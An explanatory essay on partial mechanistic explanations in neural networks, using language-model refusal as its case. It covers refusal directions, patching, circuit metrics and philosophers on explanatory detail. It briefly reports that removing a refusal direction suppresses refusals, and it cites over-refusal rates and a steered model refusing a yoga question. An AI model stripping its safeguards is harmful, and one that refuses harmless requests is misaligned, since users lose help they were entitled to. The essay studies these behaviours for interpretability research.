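# Partial mechanistic explanations of coarse behavioural facts in neural networks

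## What is being explained, and the parts of a language model that explain it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Developers design the training procedure, but the procedure sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Researchers therefore look inside a trained network for the parts that cause a behaviour, and test their guesses by changing those parts and watching the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the field's name to causal mechanisms, the functions that turn causes into effects in a causal model.

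This work usually yields a partial mechanistic explanation, which identifies some of the causes inside the network and leaves others unspecified. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists incompleteness first among the field's limitations, since finding one causal pathway does not reveal how many others contribute. How serious this limitation is depends on what the account has to explain. The best-studied case is refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests.

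### One refusal, three questions

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the chat model Llama-3 8B Instruct for a defamatory article about a US president's supposed heroin habit. The model replied, "I cannot create content that defames a U.S. president or any individual", and offered to help with something else.

If we ask why the model refused at all, the explained fact (the exact statement about behaviour that an explanation has to account for) is only that the reply was a refusal. This is a coarse fact, meaning that many different detailed behaviours would make it true, such as a curt refusal, an apology or a lecture on libel law.

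One fact to explain is that the model refused this request but would presumably have written a critical article about a president's tax policy. This fact covers two prompts, so it isn't true of a model that refuses everything. Researchers study such contrasts with matched prompts. *XSTest* (2023), a test set for needless refusals, contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts made by minimal edits. For example, "kill a Python process" is paired with "kill a person". The test set includes unsafe prompts because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

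The fact that the model used those exact words is at the fine end of the scale, because only one string of text makes it true. The three facts are not nested, however. A model that replied to every prompt with the same sentence about defamation would satisfy the fact about wording, but it would not respond differently to harmful and harmless requests.

These facts can vary separately in real models. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same requests paired with different replies. One version learned from refusals that open with a stock apology and then give reasons, and another learned from the reasons alone. Both decline to explain how to blow up a house. Asked how to blow up a balloon, the version trained on apologies declines again, while the other gives instructions. Each version complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench,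 but on XSTest's safe prompts the version trained on apologies complied 39% of the time and the other 71%. An account of why the model refuses harmful requests could be equally true of both versions without explaining that 32-point gap. The wording of refusals can also vary separately from their frequency. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found internal changes that raised refusal rates to similar levels but produced refusals in different styles.

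Most mechanistic work tries to explain the coarser facts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish research into why a model made one decision from research into how it solves a general class of problems, and they place mechanistic interpretability in the second tradition. That a model refuses harmful requests is a fact about a general class, while its exact sentence about defamation is one decision, or more precisely a series of about twenty small ones.

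### From tokens to a reply

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, and a transformer begins by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer then reads the stream and adds to it twice. Writing $x_i^{(l)}$ for the stream at position $i$ when layer $l$ begins, and leaving out some rescaling steps, the update is

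$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Because each step is an addition, the final vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers added. It therefore makes sense to ask how much one part contributed.

The attention term moves information between positions. Each layer has several parallel attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of the values to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It projects the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and projects the result back.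 Barez and colleagues describe attention as mostly routing and combining information, and MLPs as transforming it and often retrieving facts. In the defamation case, to give a hypothetical example, heads might carry the sense of "defamatory" and "president" to the end of the prompt, where MLPs might combine the two.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Arditi and colleagues always picked the most probable token, so this step added no randomness to their results.

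A chat template marks where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. It places one marker before the user's request, another after it, and then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Many refusal studies read the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the request. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the request's last token and the tokens after it have access to the whole request. Unlike the request's last token, the template tokens are the same whatever the user asked, so a difference in the stream there between two prompts reflects what attention has brought in from the request, or the request's length. Joad and colleagues read the token immediately before the reply and treat it as the model's "decision state". The vector at that position determines whether the reply opens with "I cannot" or "Sure".

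### Directions, latents and circuits

To explain behaviour in terms of these vectors, researchers need units smaller than a whole vector. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to use as such a unit. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads.

Activations are the numbers a network computes on a given input. A direction is a unit vector in the space of activations, along which the network may represent a property. Multiplying an activation vector by the direction, coordinate by coordinate, and summing the results measures how strongly the property is present. For example, removing the refusal direction from a chat model's activations reduces refusals, and adding it produces them. The hypothesis that networks represent every concept as a direction has known counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation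 that holds in some settings. They also warn that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only structure that represents it.

Sparse autoencoders look for many directions at once, without a researcher naming the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a list of coefficients $z$, one for each entry in a large dictionary, and then rebuilds $h$ from the list. Its training minimises

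$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $D$ does the rebuilding. The left-hand term penalises a poor copy, the other penalises large coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Each dictionary entry is a latent, and each latent has its own direction in the original space. The dictionaries that Joad and colleagues used for the model Gemma-2-9B-IT have 16,384 latents per layer. They labelled one latent "visual art request", for example, because it responds to requests for drawings, which a text model cannot supply.

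A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour. The standard example is induction heads, which help a model continue "ABABA" with "B": some heads search for an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe use this example to show that researchers can hold mechanistic accounts to different standards. Some want a complete causal path from input to output. The induction-head account does not meet that standard, because it does not explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern or how it turns attention to the earlier "B" into a prediction of "B".

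Circuits can also be coarse or fine. In the survey's terms, a capability circuit should reproduce performance across a whole dataset of prompts, while a query-level circuit traces the decision on a single input. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, and behaviour that unfolds over a long reply remains hard to trace. This is less of a problem for refusal, at least when the first token determines whether the model refuses.

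### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching starts from two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation matters to the difference between the prompts. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as a form of causal mediation analysis, because it sets an intermediate variable to the value it would have had under another input. The variable mediates the input's effect on the output if that effect passes through it.

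The comparison prompt determines what patching can find. If we replace the Louvre with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, patching will locate where the model keeps track of language. It cannot find parts that handle what the two prompts share. Patching between "kill a person" and "kill a Python process" can therefore find what separates a refused request from an answered one, but not the parts that run identically on both, such as those that keep the reply in English.

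The direction of copying also matters. The clean run shows the behaviour, and the corrupted run does not. Copying a part's clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with toy circuits that these tests can disagree. If a later component needs input from both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, so the sufficiency test misses A. If the later component needs only one of the two, breaking A alone does nothing because B still supplies the input, so the necessity test misses A. *PatchLens* treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, but the toy circuits show that this inference can be wrong.

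Positive results also need careful interpretation. In another of their toy circuits, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Patching in the neuron's clean value is enough to restore the prediction, because that value already reflects the head's output. A researcher who stopped there would have found a sufficient cause but missed the earlier step it depends on. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports, from experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, that results also depend on how the output is measured and how the prompt is corrupted.

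Ablation removes a part by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset, or by deleting only the component along one direction. If the behaviour then fails, it depended on that part under the test conditions. Ablation is less precise than patching, because an activation carries many kinds of information and removing it does damage if any of them matters. A model that produces only gibberish no longer refuses requests, so when choosing among candidate directions, Arditi and colleagues looked for one whose removal stopped refusals and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible.

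Steering adds a chosen vector to the model's activations. When the refusal direction was added, Gemma 7B IT declined to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. This shows that the vector can produce a refusal, but not that ordinary refusals arise the same way. Joad and colleagues say that they add and remove directions to test their relevance "rather than to establish causal mediation".

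### How models learn to refuse, and who counts as refusing

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Refusal comes mostly from later training on requests paired with suitable replies. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three versions of this later training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies; in the reasoning-augmented version, the example replies also include reasoning for the safety decision; in preference training, the model learns to favour a chosen reply over a rejected one. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 65.5% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, a set of direct and disguised harmful requests. The three methods reduced that to 34.3%, 6.7% and 1.2% respectively. The model learned much less well which requests to refuse. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, rose from 6.0% to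 59.6%, 42.8% and 34.4% on XSTest's safe prompts.

Those percentages come from two scoring methods. A classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged the harmful answers, while a list of stock phrases identified the over-refusals. Gemma-2-9B had an over-refusal rate of 0.8% after reasoning-augmented training, but the true rate could be higher, because a model trained to reason may refuse in words that aren't on the list.

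*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to score refusals: searching for keywords, running a classifier trained for the purpose, and asking a general language model to judge. *SLDR* (2026) gives a typical keyword rule, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of six strings, including "cannot", "sorry" and "it's important to". This rule would count a helpful page on weightlifting as a refusal if it mentioned that it's important to warm up. It would also miss the refusal in Kim and Kim's house example. There, the model trained only on reasons calls the act "highly illegal and dangerous" and suggests professional help for problems with the home, but the passage they print contains none of the six strings.

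The accuracy of phrase matching depends on the models and the prompts. On replies to XSTest where human annotators agreed with one another, Joad and colleagues found that phrase matching agreed with the humans 90.0% of the time and a classifier called WildGuard 96.3%. Keyword matching did much worse in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026). It missed 41 of the 94 refusals among 200 replies from 32 models to biological requests, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. GPT-4o, used as a judge, matched the human labels on 94% of the same 200 replies. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models that respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject or leaving information out, without using a stock refusal phrase.

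Even with better judges, researchers still have to choose what counts as a refusal. Under the written rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a reply that stays on the harmful topic but omits the usable details is a refusal, and a request for clarification on a vague but harmless prompt is ambiguous. WildGuard tends to label clarifying replies as refusals, and the human annotators in Joad and colleagues' study disagreed about how to label them.

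Each rule therefore defines a slightly different fact to explain, and an explanation of one may not explain another. If an intervention removed only a model's habit of apologising, a search for refusal phrases would no longer detect refusals, but a judge checking whether the user got a usable answer would find no change. Arditi and colleagues guarded against this by scoring every reply for both refusal phrases and, using Llama Guard 2, harmful content.

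## When an incomplete account is enough

An explanation can leave out most of a mechanism and still answer the question asked. Philosophers of science have argued for half a century about when this happens. Some hold that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, while others think every gap should be filled. Their examples mostly involve pegs, pigeons and nerve cells, but the same dispute arises when a researcher has found only one of the causes of refusal in a language model.

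### Why this rather than that

When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly said that was where the money was. Alan Garfinkel used the story in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) to show that the same words can be used to ask two different questions. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton's answer, though true, only explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocers.

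Bas van Fraassen generalised the point in *The Scientific Image* (1980). A why-question has a topic and a contrast class, the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam and not Eve, why the apple and not a pear, or why he ate it and didn't throw it away. An answer has to favour the topic over the alternatives. Adam's hunger may explain why he ate the apple instead of throwing it away, but not why he ate an apple instead of a pear, since a pear would have satisfied his hunger equally well.

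To explain why Llama-3 refused the defamation request rather than complied, a researcher needs a cause that would have been different if the model had complied. That excludes the parts of the model that keep the reply in English.

Irrelevant detail can also mislead. In another of Garfinkel's examples, a fox catches a rabbit in a wood with many foxes. The rabbit's path, the fox's position and the time explain why that fox caught the rabbit at that moment, rather than another fox an hour later. But if we use these details to explain why the rabbit died rather than survived, we may wrongly conclude that a different path would have saved it. Another fox would probably have caught it, so the number of foxes explains the death better than the movements of any one fox.

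In *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), Hilary Putnam describes a board with two holes, a square one an inch across and a round one an inch in diameter. A rigid cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side, passes through the square hole but not the round one, because its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. With enough computing power, someone could list the position and velocity of every atom in the peg and the board, and deduce that the peg never gets through the round hole. Putnam thought this deduction was at best a terrible explanation, because it buries the facts that matter (rigidity and shape) among countless facts that don't.

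Elliott Sober disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he argued in 1999 that adding lower-level detail never spoils an explanation, and that the worst anyone can say of the detail is that it "explains too much". He added that the lower-level parts produce the higher-level result. He has a point, since the atoms do stop the peg and the long deduction contains no error. But the deduction covers only one peg in one exact state, while the geometrical explanation covers every rigid peg that is too wide for its hole, including this one.

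Putnam's position is easier to accept for neural networks, because the equivalent of the list of atoms is already available. Anyone with a model's weights can record every number the model computes before it writes "I cannot", and those numbers determine the probability of each token. Researchers don't regard this record as an explanation of refusal, so they look for the few numbers in it that matter.

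### Causes with the right amount of detail

Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) proposes a rule for choosing how much detail to include when describing a cause. In its example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. "Scarlet" is too specific a description of the cause, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, and "coloured" is too general, because it would have ignored blue. "Red" is proportional to the effect, meaning that it includes what the pecking required and nothing more.

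James Woodward applied the idea to variables, which are properties or quantities that can take at least two values. On his account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C, acting on E only through C, would change E or its probability. A good explanation therefore shows how E would have differed if C had been different. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" gives the right answer for every colour, while one with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" gives the wrong answer for crimson.

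People also prefer coarse causes for less principled reasons. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a commentary on Woodward's work, compares "smoking causes lung cancer" with a generalisation about smoking at least 100,000 high-tar cigarettes over twenty years. The longer version can represent more of how cancer depends on smoking, but people still choose the shorter one, plausibly because it is simpler and easier to use. Lung cancer depends on how much someone smokes, so the shorter version omits relevant detail, unlike "red" as the cause of the pigeon's pecking. A researcher who reports a single cause of refusal could be omitting relevant detail or only irrelevant detail.

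In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens gives a procedure for finding the right level of detail in an explanation. The explainer starts with true statements that causally entail an event, meaning that the event follows from them logically and the steps of the derivation match the steps of the causal process. The explainer then deletes statements or replaces them with weaker ones, as long as the event still follows. When nothing more can be deleted or weakened without breaking the derivation, the remaining statements describe what made a difference to the event.

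Suppose a 150-gram stone hits a window at 20 metres per second and the window shatters. An explanation of why the window shattered can omit the stone's colour and replace its exact speed with a minimum speed. Explaining the precise pattern of cracks takes longer, because the exact speed, the angle and the point of impact all have to be included. Similarly, an account of why Llama-3 refused could leave out much more than an account of the exact wording of its reply.

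Without a further constraint, the procedure would delete too much. A sonic boom would also have shattered the window, so "a stone or a sonic boom hit the window" still entails the shattering and is weaker than "a stone hit the window". Strevens blocks this step by requiring cohesion, which means that the different ways a cause could occur must be close neighbours in the underlying physics. The review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the result as the account that best combines generality, cohesion and accuracy.

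Cohesion is hard to judge, however. The philosopher Angela Potochnik points out that ecologists seem happy to apply the Lotka–Volterra equations to very different kinds of predators and prey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physics probably does not give a principled basis for such judgments, but something is missing when very different systems behave alike and nobody can explain why. The explanation "the model refuses because the request is harmful" could have the same fault. If requests about weapons and requests about defamation trigger refusal through unrelated parts of the network, "harmful" groups different causes together, much like "a stone or a sonic boom".

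Strevens also allows explainers to take part of a causal story for granted, as a framework, and explain only the rest. The explanation is acceptable relative to that framework, though explaining how the assumed part works would deepen it. Most accounts of refusal, for example, take for granted that some earlier process detects harm, and explain what happens afterwards.

### The case for filling the gaps

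The philosopher Carl Craver has done the most to defend the demand for detailed explanations. In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), he places explanatory models on a continuum from mechanism sketches to ideally complete descriptions. A sketch describes some of a mechanism's parts, activities or organisation but leaves gaps. An ideally complete description includes everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. Few if any models are that complete, and Craver grants that such a model would be unwieldy and unilluminating to people.

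Craver worries most about hidden gaps. A black box or a question mark in a diagram is harmless as a placeholder for future work. Filler terms such as "encode", "process", "represent" and "inhibit" are more dangerous, because they sound like descriptions of an activity but may only mean that some unknown process does the job. If people forget that the term is provisional, they are left with what Craver calls "an illusion of understanding". Interpretability papers use these words constantly. "Layer 14 encodes harmfulness" could summarise a detailed finding about how the layer computes something and how later layers use the result, or only mean that a classifier trained on layer 14's activations can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

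An account can also have no gaps and be wrong. A how-possibly model describes parts that could produce the behaviour, without evidence that the system contains them. A slide rule can multiply numbers using logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way. Similarly, a researcher could write a short program that refuses any request containing a dangerous word. Even if the program agreed with a chat model on every test prompt, it would not show how the model decides.

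Craver supports the demand for mechanisms by arguing that people who understand a mechanism can predict and control it when conditions change. The evidence includes Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees, which had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. When Povinelli put a trap in the tube's floor, only three of seven learned to insert the stick from the end furthest from the peanut. Povinelli then turned the tube over so that the trap, now on top, could catch nothing. The chimpanzees that had learned the rule kept following it. They had apparently learned which action worked without learning why, so they could not tell when it was no longer necessary.

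Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse is the standard case in this debate. Their equations predict many electrical properties of neurons in many species, but they insisted that the model did not explain the impulse. It included changes in the cell membrane without specifying the molecular mechanism behind them. Craver agrees with them and regards the model as a sketch that later researchers filled in.

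Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, extended this view to functional analysis, which explains a capacity by dividing it into simpler tasks. "The model checks the request for harm, then chooses a reply" is a functional analysis. They argue that such an account is a mechanism sketch, which becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone supplies the missing structure. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* contends that functional analysis is a separate kind of explanation if what makes something a task does not depend on the mechanism that performs it. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver use reasons about what functional analyses should be to support a claim about what they are. When interpretability researchers write that a model "checks for harm", they usually mean that some part of the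 network does the checking, so they need evidence of that part whichever side of this dispute is right.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) raise the same worry about AI research in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They complain that many studies treat locating a component as if it were explaining a behaviour. Researchers may find a neuron that affects the output without specifying what the neuron does, or map a circuit without describing its steps. Vilas and colleagues warn that incomplete proposals can cause "a false sense of understanding". Their example is research on how GPT models recall facts. Earlier work had located factual information in the MLPs of the middle layers, which suggested that editing those layers was the way to change a fact. Later experiments found that knowing where the information is stored does not guarantee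 that editing it there will work. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers may have given the MLPs the wrong role because nobody had set out, step by step, how the model produced its answer.

This example counts against inferring where an edit will work from where information is located, but it doesn't show that every account needs more detail. Vilas and colleagues accept that a complete explanation at one level can ignore details at another, and they cite accounts of factual recall that describe what modules do without mentioning neurons. They object to accounts that leave out steps at the chosen level.

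### Which details are relevant

In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, Levy and Bechtel (2013) answer the demand for detail by arguing that organisation alone can explain a behaviour. They discuss network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in biological networks. In one motif, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z needs both X and Y. When X turns on, Z starts only after enough of Y's product has built up, but when X turns off, Z stops at once. The same happens with any genes connected in this way with similar timing. Adding the chemistry of three particular genes would not better explain why only switching on is delayed.

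*Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) goes further and argues that even ideally complete mechanistic explanations involve abstraction and don't need maximal detail. Craver's position is closer to this than critics sometimes suppose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he denies holding that more detail is always better and points to passages about unwieldy complete descriptions.

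Craver and David Kaplan set out the revised position in 2020. They hold that more relevant details are better, where a detail is relevant only if it helps explain why one outcome occurred rather than a stated alternative. A complete mechanism for that contrast contains all the relevant factors and nothing else. This brings the defenders of completeness close to the view of Garfinkel and van Fraassen. An explanation of Putnam's peg can be complete without mentioning the peg's colour, because the colour is irrelevant.

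If a researcher finds a signal that determines whether a chat model refuses a request, the process that computes the signal from the request is also relevant to whether the model refuses. Craver and Kaplan would count leaving this process out as a loss. Strevens would let the researcher put it in the framework as a black box, though he would agree that the explanation is deeper without one. An account can therefore be enough to answer a question correctly even when a better account is possible.

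Researchers also have to decide how detailed an explanation should be. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, notes that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and that practical considerations and people's interests set the lowest level of description. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has one true division into parts. Sparse autoencoders give finer or coarser sets of latents depending on the experimenter's choices, and researchers often treat this as a failure to find the real ones. Williams and colleagues reply that different divisions may suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

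### Choosing the variables

If researchers are free to choose the parts, they may choose ones that make their account look better than it is. Laura Franklin-Hall made this objection to Woodward in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's "Variables Problem"* (2016). In the pigeon example, suppose the cause variable has only the values "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so "scarlet" looks like a perfectly proportional cause. The pigeon would also peck at crimson, which would show that "scarlet" is too specific, but the variable has no value for crimson.

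Requiring the values to cover every possibility creates the opposite problem. The most successful variable may have the values "something that makes the pigeon peck" and "nothing that makes the pigeon peck". The first value covers red targets and everything else that would work, perhaps including an electric current in the right nerve. The variable never gives a wrong prediction, but it explains almost nothing. Franklin-Hall concludes that Woodward's theory either gives no grounds for preferring coarse explanations to fine ones or leads to explanations so coarse that they are nearly empty.

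Woodward's later work on conditional irrelevance (2021) answers part of this objection. Once we know that the target is red, learning that it is scarlet tells us nothing more about whether the pigeon will peck. The finer variable therefore has no advantage in explaining whether the pigeon pecks, although it might in explaining how hard it pecks. The trick with scarlet and cyan still works unless we state which colours the account covers. Woodward's theory already allows for such a limit through invariance, the range of changes over which a causal generalisation holds. For example, Hooke's law gives the force of a spring correctly until someone stretches the spring too far.

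A variable defined only as "something that makes the model refuse" does not explain refusal if researchers can measure it only by waiting for the reply. A mechanistic account has to identify a part of the network that researchers can measure and change before the reply appears.

### Three working conditions

We can now state when a partial mechanistic explanation is enough for a given explained fact:

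1. The part that the account names differs between the contrasted cases.
2. Given the state of that part, the omitted details make no difference to the explained fact, over a stated range of inputs and interventions.
3. The account marks its gaps as gaps.

The requirement that an explanation cite a difference comes from Garfinkel and van Fraassen. It is weak on its own, because many things differ between a refused request and an answered one without causing the refusal. In one of Craver's examples, a barometer reading differs between sunny and stormy days but does not cause the weather.

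The requirement that omitted details make no difference, which combines Strevens's deletions with Woodward's conditional irrelevance, excludes the barometer. If we hold the needle still while the air pressure falls, the storm comes anyway, so an omitted detail makes a difference even though the reading is the same. In symbols, let $r$ be the state of the named part, $u$ the omitted details and $F(r,u)$ the explained fact. The condition is that

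$$F(r,u) = F(r,u')$$

for every $r$, $u$ and $u'$ that the stated inputs and interventions can produce together. The theory of causal abstraction develops this idea formally, by comparing matching interventions on a simple model and a detailed one.

Craver requires researchers to mark the gaps in their explanations. This requirement concerns what they claim, since marking a gap in a diagram doesn't change the network. A researcher who leaves gaps unmarked claims more than anyone has tested, and readers will rely on the untested part.

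### Three harm detectors

A toy model shows how the conditions work. It has three harm detectors, $d_1$ for weapons, $d_2$ for fraud and $d_3$ for defamation. Each is 1 if it fires and 0 if it does not. Their sum is the refusal signal,

$$r = d_1 + d_2 + d_3,$$

and the model refuses if $r \ge 1$. The wording depends on which detectors fired, because a refusal mentions each kind of harm that the model found.

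| $r$ | Detector states ($d_1d_2d_3$) | Reply | Possible refusal wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | Answers | None |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | Refuses | 3 |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | Refuses | 3 |
| 3 | 111 | Refuses | 1 |

Suppose a user asks for a defamatory article, and only the defamation detector fires. If the user instead asks for a fair article about the same person, no detector fires. The signal $r$ is 1 for the first request and 0 for the second. If we hold $r$ at 1 while switching off the defamation detector and switching on the fraud detector, the model still refuses. It also refuses under every other change to the detectors that leaves $r$ at 1, so $r$ alone explains why the model refused.

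It does not explain the wording. The switch from defamation to fraud left $r$ at 1 but changed what the refusal mentions. Someone who knew only $r$ could predict in all eight detector states whether the model refuses, but could guess the exact reply correctly in at most four, because $r = 1$ and $r = 2$ each allow three different wordings. An account of the wording has to include the individual detectors.

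Strevens's procedure would remove more detail from the account of refusal. Whether $r$ is 1, 2 or 3 makes no difference to whether the model refuses, so "$r$ is at least 1" can replace the exact value. An account that cites only one detector would be too specific, like the account of one fox. If a request involves both weapons and fraud, switching off the weapons detector leaves $r$ at 1 and the model still refuses. A researcher could hide this problem by testing only prompts that activate the weapons detector alone or no detector at all, which is Franklin-Hall's trick with scarlet and cyan.

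Even the successful account has gaps. "Detector" is a filler term, since the account doesn't specify how $d_1$ recognises a request about weapons. It also omits the steps that turn $r \ge 1$ into the words of a refusal. Stated carefully, the account is that some unidentified process sets the three detectors, their sum determines whether the model refuses, and another unidentified process writes the reply. Filling in either process would deepen the account without changing its explanation of why the model refused.

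Omitting a fourth route to refusal would be more serious. Suppose another component, $b$, detects certain phrases from training and triggers a refusal directly, without changing $r$. The model then refuses if $r \ge 1$ or $b = 1$. When $r$ is 0, whether the model refuses depends on $b$, which the account omits, so the account no longer meets the second condition.

Watching the model may not reveal this. If $b$ fires only on harmful requests that also set off a detector, $r$ will predict every refusal. The researcher has to intervene by setting $r$ to 0 on harmful requests. If $b$ fires on 30 of 100 such requests, the model will still refuse those 30. If $b$ fires on only 1 in 100, a researcher who tests 20 chosen at random has about an 82% chance of seeing no refusals.

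Part of the account remains true even if an extra route is found, as has happened in some real networks. A signal of at least 1 is still enough to produce a refusal, and $r$ still explains refusals on requests where $b$ is inactive. The researcher can limit the account to those requests or add $b$ to it. But when both routes are active, $r$ cannot explain why the model refused rather than complied, because the model would have refused without $r$.

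## Measuring how much an incomplete account explains

An account of refusal that omits a second route leaves out more if that route triggers 30 refusals in 100 than if it triggers only one. Researchers therefore need a graded measure to compare incomplete accounts. They have scored circuits by running them without the rest of the network, tested simple causal models against networks under matching interventions, and measured how surprising a behaviour remains given the explanation. All of these scores depend on exactly which fact is being explained.

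### Scoring a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper proposes a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce attention to "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output.

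"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the circuit by replacing the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name comes next, but not which name. The MLPs ran as usual, so the account does not explain their contribution. The output measure was the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ the average when the outputs of all heads outside the circuit are replaced.

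A faithful circuit $C$ performs about as well as the full model $M$, so $\lvert F(M)-F(C)\rvert$ should be small, where $F$ measures performance. The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

Completeness requires the circuit to contain every part that the model uses for the task. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same circuit and answers correctly if either copy works. One copy is perfectly faithful, although it is only half of the mechanism. To expose the missing half, the researcher removes parts from both the circuit and the model and checks that they still match. For every set $K$ of parts in the circuit, the gap

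$$\lvert F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\rvert$$

should be small. If $K$ is the whole of the known copy, nothing remains of the circuit, but the model still answers correctly using the other copy.

Minimality requires every part to matter. For each part $v$ of the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other parts such that removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

$$\lvert F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\rvert.$$

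All 26 heads passed this test, though for some the change was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

Completeness was harder to establish. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a step-by-step search for the most damaging subset found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's score. They also tested a simpler circuit that left out two classes of heads. Its output came within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so faithfulness alone would have favoured it, but it was less complete and did worse when they removed random subsets.

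### How the output measure changes the score

The logit difference compares two words and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. Suppose that on a typical prompt some circuit gives "Mary" a probability of 5% and "John" 0.2%. This hypothetical circuit gets a very different score on each measure:

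| Fact to explain | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model prefers "Mary" to "John" | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| How strongly it prefers "Mary" (logit difference) | 3.56 | 3.22 | 90% |
| How probable "Mary" is as the next word | 49% | 5% | 10% |

The circuit fully explains the coarse preference, but not why the model is so likely to write "Mary" at all.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) uses a stricter measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of every possible next token. Instead of the average, it reports the largest divergence in a big sample of inputs, along with high percentiles. A worst-case score suits a claim such as "the model refuses harmful requests however they are worded" better, because an average can hide a few wordings for which the account is wrong.

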